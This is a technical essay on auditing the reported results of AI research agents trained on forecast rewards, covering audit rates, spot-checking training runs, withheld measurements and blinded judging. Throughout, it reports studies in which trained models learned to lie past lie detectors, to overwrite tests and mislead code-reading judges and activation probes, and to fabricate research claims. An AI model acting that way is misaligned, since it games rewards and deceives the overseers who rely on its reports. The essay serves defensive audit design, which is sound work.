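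Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the system finds, because experts would have had to search every paper in full. But their comparison of two coding agents suggests that the system missed many fabrications. The 98.6% figure is for Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, of which the experts confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in similar ways, Claude Code found at most 142 of 270 fabrications, or 53%. A developer using a check with that recall would have to audit at least 27% of reports at F = 4, instead of 18%.

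Codex made more detections but also more false accusations, and 20% of its flags were wrong. It often called a claim fabricated when the experts thought there was too little evidence to judge. A developer could use an agent like Codex to find suspicious reports and a stricter check to decide on penalties.

### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor that reads only the finished report is likely to miss most fabrications. In papers submitted to a conference for AI authors, AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found. Most of those concerns were about contradictions within the text, and few were about the code.

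In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much access to logs and code helps detect faults in AI-run research. They examined projects by two AI research systems for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing test scores. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them sound, and inserted the fault by hand where it was rare. A language model then judged each project, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

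The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the papers, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had logs and code. It improved most on data leakage, from 46% to 80%.

*BenchShield* (2026) shows that a log of the agent's activity isn't always enough to detect cheating. A language model read the task, the agent's own view of its run and the resulting score, but no records from the host machine. Across 40 runs, the model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

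The threshold with false alarms shows what these error rates would mean if they applied to false reports. The table again assumes a belief of 0.7 and F = 4.

| Auditor's evidence | False reports recognized | Honest reports wrongly flagged | Reports to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone (Luo and colleagues) | 47% | 44% | Auditing all of them is not enough |
| Paper, logs and code (Luo and colleagues) | 78% | 30% | 27% |
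| Agent's view of the run (*BenchShield*) | 35% | 62.5% | Auditing all of them is not enough |

Even with logs and code, the false alarms would reduce an honest agent's average reward from 0.79 to 0.41. If a re-run before any penalty confirmed 90% of the correct accusations and only 10% of the wrong ones, the developer would audit 21% of reports and the honest agent would average 0.76. The re-runs would add little to the cost, because only reports flagged by the first check would need them.

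### Which reports to audit first

An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts gains nothing by falsely reporting that its forecast was wrong, so the developer can concentrate audits on reports that agree with the forecast.

Among those, confident forecasts deserve more attention because they pay more. Das and colleagues study this problem for benefit applications and loans, where some claims bring larger payments than others. In their solution, the chance of an audit rises with the payment, so that no false claim is much more attractive than another. A similar rule for forecasts above 0.5 sets the detection probability for a report of success at

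(2p − 1)/(1 − (1 − p)² + F)

where p is the forecast. The top line is the gain from one lie, and the bottom line is what the agent loses if the developer detects it.

| Forecast | Detection probability needed, F = 1 | Detection probability needed, F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The figure of 0.21 was too low as a single rate for all reports, but it is enough here because an agent that switches to a more confident forecast now faces more audits and can't profit from the switch. If an honest agent's forecasts were all 0.7 and a check recognized 80% of lies, the developer would audit 7% of its reports at F = 4. With the same check, the safe single rate of 1/(1 + F) would require auditing 25%.

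In the setting Zhang and colleagues studied, an auditor that concentrates on the factors a model reports as important gives the model an incentive to report them as unimportant, because every check carries some risk of an undeserved penalty from noise. A simulated agent that maximized its expected score reported 37% of the factors as having no influence, even though the scoring rule was proper. When the auditor allocated 10% of its budget without regard to the reports, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

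Forecast-based audits would have a milder version of the problem. If the check wrongly flags 5% of honest reports and catches 80% of false ones, an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 does best to forecast 0.66, because modest forecasts lead to fewer audits. This distortion is small but grows with the false-alarm rate. The developer should also audit some reports at random, including reports of failure. Those audits can reveal honest mistakes and lies told for other reasons, which a rule based only on the forecast reward would miss.

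Checks that take little compute don't need to be targeted. A program can compare every report with the run record, and the developer can save re-runs for the random sample and for results it is about to rely on.

### Scoring only the audited experiments

A developer can also avoid penalties by rewarding the agent only for audited experiments, based on the audited outcome. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, include this in a scheme for groups of agents whose stated confidence decides whose work gets used. They choose the audits at random, regardless of what the agents report or what happened, and divide each audited score by the audit rate.

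With a 10% audit rate, an honest agent that forecasts 0.7 receives 9.1 or 5.1 in a tenth of its experiments and nothing in the rest. It still averages 0.79. A false report can't raise this average, however rare the audits are, because the formula doesn't use the agent's own report.

The drawback is that the reward is noisier, with a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 0.18 if the developer audited every experiment. Leaving the unaudited experiments out of training removes most of the extra noise and keeps the same incentive, but then the agent learns to forecast from only one experiment in ten.

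The agent also has no reason to report the other 90% truthfully, since it earns the same whatever it writes. If the developer wants to use those results, it can add a penalty for false reports, and even a small one would make honesty the better choice. This combination seems safer than relying on penalties alone, provided that the audit can establish the true outcome and not just flag suspicious reports.

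### Training against an imperfect audit

All these calculations use the same probability of detection for every lie. A real check misses some kinds of lies more often than others, and training can teach the agent to tell the kinds that the check tends to miss. The developer would then see fewer false reports even though the agent was no more honest.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with rewards much like those above. They trained language models to answer questions about information in their instructions. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that a lie detector missed earned 2, and a lie it caught earned −1. If detection were random, lying would on average score no higher than telling the truth once the detector caught a third of the lies.

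The models needed far more detection than the threshold calculation predicts. When they were trained with a method that learns from a model's own attempts, over 85% of answers were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies in the original data. The models had learned to lie in ways that the detector missed. The shift to deception was abrupt, as the calculation predicts.

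Training produced honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or at lower detection rates if the developers strongly penalized the model for moving away from an honest starting version. Training the model on a fixed set of answers, instead of letting it try its own, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. That method is harder to apply to research agents, which improve largely by trying things.

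Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, separated the effects of random and predictable monitor errors. They trained a small model on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests, and penalized it when a monitor flagged cheating. They simulated some monitors by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random in a fixed share of cases. With these monitors, the results matched a simple calculation of whether cheating would earn the model more reward than not cheating.

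The real monitors were a language model judge that read the code and a probe that read the trained model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating, and simulated monitors with similar or lower accuracy did as well or better. The trained model had learned to explain its cheating in reassuring ways that misled the judge, and to change its internal activity in ways that misled the probe. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

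*Gaia2* (2026) reports a similar failure in training for office-style tasks. An agent learned to confuse the language model that judged its work, and adding another check stopped this.

These results favour audits based on measurement. If the developer retrains the classifier and scores it on private images, the remaining errors come mostly from random variation between runs, and persuasive writing can't change them. The threshold is then a reasonable guide, but it could be much too low if a language model instead reads the report and decides whether it seems honest.

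Das and colleagues prove that in their model a larger penalty never hurts the auditor. But Wong and colleagues found that heavy or frequent penalties encourage evasion, because avoiding the monitor becomes the main way to raise the reward. Large penalties can also make the differences between honest forecasts count for less in training. Wong and colleagues' training method compares 16 attempts at the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards. If one attempt receives a reward of −4 and the others are honest forecasts of 0.7, the rescaling shrinks the differences between the honest rewards about sixfold.

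The developer should also limit what the agent learns about the audit. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep revising rejected work until it passed review. Undetected cheating was about twice as common when agents received detailed feedback as when they received only a rejection.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that plays no part in training. Suppose the regular audit finds false reports in 2% of experiments early in training and 0.2% later. If re-runs that never affect the reward show the same drop, the agent has probably become more honest. If the re-runs still show 2%, it has learned to pass the audit. The developer should then improve the audit and return to an earlier version of the agent. Adding the separate re-runs to the reward would give the agent a reason to evade them too.

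## Experiments that are too costly or impossible to repeat

Re-runs, replications and many audits require repeating the experiment, which isn't always possible. A very large training run may cost too much to repeat, a laboratory test may use up the only sample, and a field trial depends on one season's weather. But a resolver only needs to know what happened this time, not whether it would happen again, and other evidence can often establish that.

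### Re-running random parts of a large training run

Suppose the classifier were so large that training it took 30 days. The developer could still measure the finished model's accuracy with little compute, but it would be harder to check whether the agent trained it with the learning-rate schedule named in the forecast. Running a smaller version of the experiment may not settle this, because shrinking an experiment can reverse its conclusion, as happened in four of Yu and colleagues' replications.

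*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023) points out that repeating a whole training run takes as much computing as the original, and proposes repeating only selected segments. This relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The check has four steps:

1. The agent saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each segment, with a list of the data used in between.
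2. It publishes a hash of all these files.
3. A random number that did not exist before the hash selects a few segments.
4. The developer loads the first checkpoint of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the saved end.

If the agent altered one segment out of 100, checking five finds it 5% of the time. If it altered 20, the chance that all five checks miss them is

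80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 = 0.32

so the developer finds at least one 68% of the time.

| Segments checked, out of 100 | 1 altered | 10 altered | 20 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 42% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 90% |
| 29 | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Re-running five of these segments would take 36 hours. Shorter segments make the check faster, because the chance of catching widespread cheating depends mainly on how many segments the developer checks. If the run were divided into 10,000 segments, the developer could check 29 in about two hours and would have a 95% chance of detecting cheating if a tenth of the segments had been altered. If only one segment had been altered, the chance of finding it would be 0.3%.

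An agent that had forecast failure could ruin the classifier by training it on wrong labels in just one segment near the end. With a 5% chance of detection, the safe rule for random audits would require a penalty of 19 times the full reward. The developer should therefore always re-run the last few segments as well as the random ones, since late changes probably affect the finished model most.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of spot check on three types of small neural network, with ten checks per run. In some runs, a simulated cheat did only part of the training and invented the rest. When 10% of the run was invented, 31 to 49% of the cheats passed, depending on the network. At 30% invented, 2 to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. The spot checks also caught every cheat who used false labels throughout, because the false labels altered every segment.

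*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes tests that need less computation, such as looking for unusual jumps in the model's error, which the verifier can apply to every segment while retraining only a small number. Such tests may not find invented segments. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, statistical detectors that saw only the training records could barely distinguish partly invented runs from genuine ones, because the cheat had copied the records of real training.

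The repeated segment rarely matches the original exactly because GPU calculations differ in rounding. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) found that these differences accumulate, so a verifier can reproduce only short stretches of training. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance, the largest mismatch they would accept, by training a reference model, which made the whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining. A developer that can't afford one full re-run would need another way to set the tolerance. For their image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the model moved during a segment. One segment passed even though 15 of its 50 steps were invented.

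The agent must not learn which segments the developer will check until it has committed to the whole run. Each segment must also start where the previous one ended, and the last must end with the submitted model. Otherwise the agent could show segments from an honest run and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet implemented that test. They also did not try attacks designed to fool re-runs, which other researchers have used successfully against the original proof-of-learning method.

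### Samples that a test uses up

Chemists can often divide a sample before testing it. Suppose an agent directs a laboratory robot to make a compound with a new catalyst, and forecasts a 0.8 chance that the product will be at least 60% pure. Someone else divides the product into three coded portions. The agent keeps one, a second laboratory that doesn't know the forecast receives another, and the third goes into storage.

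If the agent reports 62% and the second laboratory measures 57%, the second result decides the outcome, and the agent's reward is 0.36 instead of 0.96. The gap doesn't prove that the agent lied. If each laboratory's measurements have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, two honestly reported results will differ by at least 5 points about 8% of the time. The sealed plan could require sending the stored portion to a third laboratory whenever the second result is close to 60%, and averaging the second and third results.

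The second laboratory can determine what its portion contained, but not how the agent made it. An agent that had forecast success could have added pure compound bought from a supplier. A signed record of the robot's actions would make this harder, as would having someone else supply and weigh the ingredients.

Some samples are too small to divide, and others decay before they can reach another laboratory. In these cases, the measuring instrument can send its raw file, with the time and settings, straight to the resolver before the agent sees it. A fixed script should calculate the result, because an agent that interprets the raw readings could shift the result without changing any data. In chromatography, for example, an instrument separates a mixture and records each substance as a peak, and the calculated amount depends on where the analyst draws the baseline under that peak.

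The file shows what the detector recorded, but not which sample was in the machine. To reduce the risk that it was the wrong sample, another person or system can load the samples in an order the agent doesn't know and include some of known composition.

### Withholding measurements that already exist

If a laboratory has already made the measurements, the developer can withhold them and ask the agent to forecast them. *Science Prediction Universe* does this with 116 tasks, 100 based on published papers and 16 on unpublished experiments. In each task, the agent reads a description of a set of experiments and ranks them by a measured result, such as reaction yield. It has up to eight hours and can run simulations and search the web.

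When the agent stops, a program in a separate container with no network connection compares the agent's ranking with the measured values. The program reads nothing else, so the agent can't improve its score by describing its work favourably. Agents were overconfident in the 63 reports that stated an expected score. The median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random.

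The answers to the public tasks are available online, although the rules forbid agents from looking for them. In 110 of 1,300 runs, a search or other tool returned something that identified the source paper. Those runs scored about 0.05 higher than comparable ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The unpublished tasks avoid this problem, and twelve of the thirteen agent configurations did better than random on them. In blind contests such as CASP, teams likewise predict protein structures that the organizers have not yet released.

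In this design, the laboratory certifies the outcome, because it recorded the result before the agent made its forecast. The agent never handles the sample, the instrument or the record, so it cannot influence or misreport the result. The score still depends on the original scientists having measured correctly.

When an experiment is new, there is no measurement yet to withhold from the agent. If the agent runs the experiment itself, a separate grading program can protect the result only after receiving it. By then the agent could have spoiled the reaction, tested the wrong sample or entered a false value. The developer could instead have an outside laboratory run the agent's proposed experiment and report only to the grading program, but would have to pay for each experiment.

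Training only on existing data would avoid that cost, but the agent would then forecast experiments that other people chose. The benchmark was meant to exclude comparisons that followed a simple trend or had nearly equal results. An agent's own proposals might include many such comparisons.

### Field studies

Nobody can repeat a farm trial under the same weather, but a second team can measure part of it while it is under way. Suppose an agent manages a fertilizer trial on 100 plots. The field staff weigh each plot's harvest, submit the figures and leave the crop in labelled bags. A random draw then selects 20 plots, and an independent team weighs the bags from those plots again.

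If the second team checks 20 of the 100 plots only for discrepancies, it has a 20% chance of finding a single false figure. As with a re-run, it is safer to let the second team's figures decide the outcome, as long as the sealed forecast includes this rule. The average is then less precise because it comes from 20 plots instead of 100. For some forecasts, the developer can use records that someone else already keeps, such as satellite images or official statistics.

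Reweighing shows how much each bag contained, but not whether the plots received equal care. An agent that had forecast success could have watered the fertilized plots more. To make this harder, an outsider can assign the fertilizer at random and keep the assignments secret from the agent and the staff. The forecast should also be about this particular trial, because one season can't settle whether the fertilizer works in general.

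### Outcomes that people judge

Some outcomes depend on human judgement, such as whether a wound has healed or which of two chatbots gives better answers. The developer can film the patient or save the answers so other people can judge the outcome later. But assessors who know which result someone hopes for may lean towards it, even if they try to be fair.

Medical researchers have measured this bias by studying clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. Only the unblinded assessors knew which treatment each patient had received. The main analysis in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the new treatment. A lower odds ratio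 makes the treatment look better.

On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36%. If blinded assessors had found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51. Later analyses of yes-or-no outcomes found smaller effects, though they probably include some of the same trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies of this kind and found an exaggeration of 14%. More recently, Salazar, Moustgaard and Bracchiglione estimated an average of about 29%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also gives results for other types of outcome.

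| Analysis | Outcome | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Yes or no | 36% of the odds ratio (4 to 57%) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Yes or no | 14% of the odds ratio (8 to 19%) |
| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Score on a scale | 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) |
| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Time until an event | 27% of the hazard ratio (7 to 43%) |

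Comparisons between different trials often show no bias from unblinded assessors. Four studies that compared trials with and without blinded assessors found almost identical average results, but they mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no difference in reported side effects, even subjective ones. Trials that blind their assessors may differ from others in ways that hide a bias, so comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients is more reliable. But those same-patient comparisons mostly concern the benefits of treatment, and unblinded assessors may not distort every kind of judgement.

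A few biased judgements can change a trial's result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that the two sets of assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and that changing the assessments of about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.9 chance that people will prefer a new chatbot in at least 110 of 200 comparisons. Blinded judges prefer it in 107, so the agent scores 0.19. If the judges had known which chatbot was new, and this had switched six judgements in the new chatbot's favour, the count would have been 113 and the agent would have scored 0.99.

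In this comparison, the judges shouldn't know which chatbot wrote each answer. Even a judge who knew the forecast would then find it hard to favour one chatbot, unless the style of the answers identified it. If the forecast is that people will rate at least 60% of one chatbot's answers as helpful, there are no labels to hide, so the judges must not know the forecast or the threshold. The medical studies measured the effect of knowing the treatment, so they don't show how much knowing the forecast would bias the judges.

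Blinded assessment usually costs little compared with the trial itself, but researchers often omit it. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined trials from four leading medical journals. In 125 of these trials, patients, doctors or others knew who was receiving which treatment, and someone had to assess the outcome. Few of those 125 trials used blinded assessors.

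### When to leave a forecast unscored

When the only evidence of an outcome is the agent's own account, the developer should leave the forecast out of training. A resolver's errors do more harm when they favour the forecast than when they are random, so the developer should ask whether the agent, or someone who knows the forecast, could change the recorded outcome undetected.

The developer should decide whether to accept a forecast for scoring when it seals the forecast, before anyone knows the result. Otherwise the agent could avoid a low score by discarding the sample after a disappointing first reading. Once the developer has accepted a forecast, a missing outcome should earn 0, as it does when the agent withholds a result. The developer can make exceptions for causes the agent couldn't have influenced, such as a fire at the second laboratory.

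Leaving forecasts unscored also changes what the agent learns. Suppose it makes 900 forecasts about computing experiments and 100 about laboratory experiments, and the developer can credibly resolve all the computing forecasts but only ten of the laboratory ones. Laboratory work then makes up 10% of the forecasts but about 1% of the scored ones. The agent would learn mainly how computing experiments turn out, and its skill might not carry over to chemistry or medicine.

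This imbalance could grow as AI agents propose more experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how agents have made hypotheses easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and costly in most sciences outside mathematics and computer science. Automated laboratories could help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields, and experiments on cells still have to wait for the cells to grow.

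If the agent chooses its own experiments, the reward can also draw it away from work that is hard to certify. An honest forecaster earns 0.75 on average from an experiment with an even chance of success, so the agent will prefer that experiment to an important field study that goes unscored and earns nothing. A fixed reward for unscored forecasts creates a different problem. If it were 0.80, the agent would prefer an unscored experiment to any scored one with a chance of success between about 28% and 72%.

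The developer can avoid both problems by deciding separately how much laboratory and field work the agent should do. It can then pay an independent party to resolve a random tenth of the costly experiments and give each of those results ten times the normal weight in training, as in Zhou and colleagues' audit scheme. In the example, ten laboratory results would count as much as 100 computing results. Weighting can't help with outcomes that nobody can credibly establish or that appear only after training ends.
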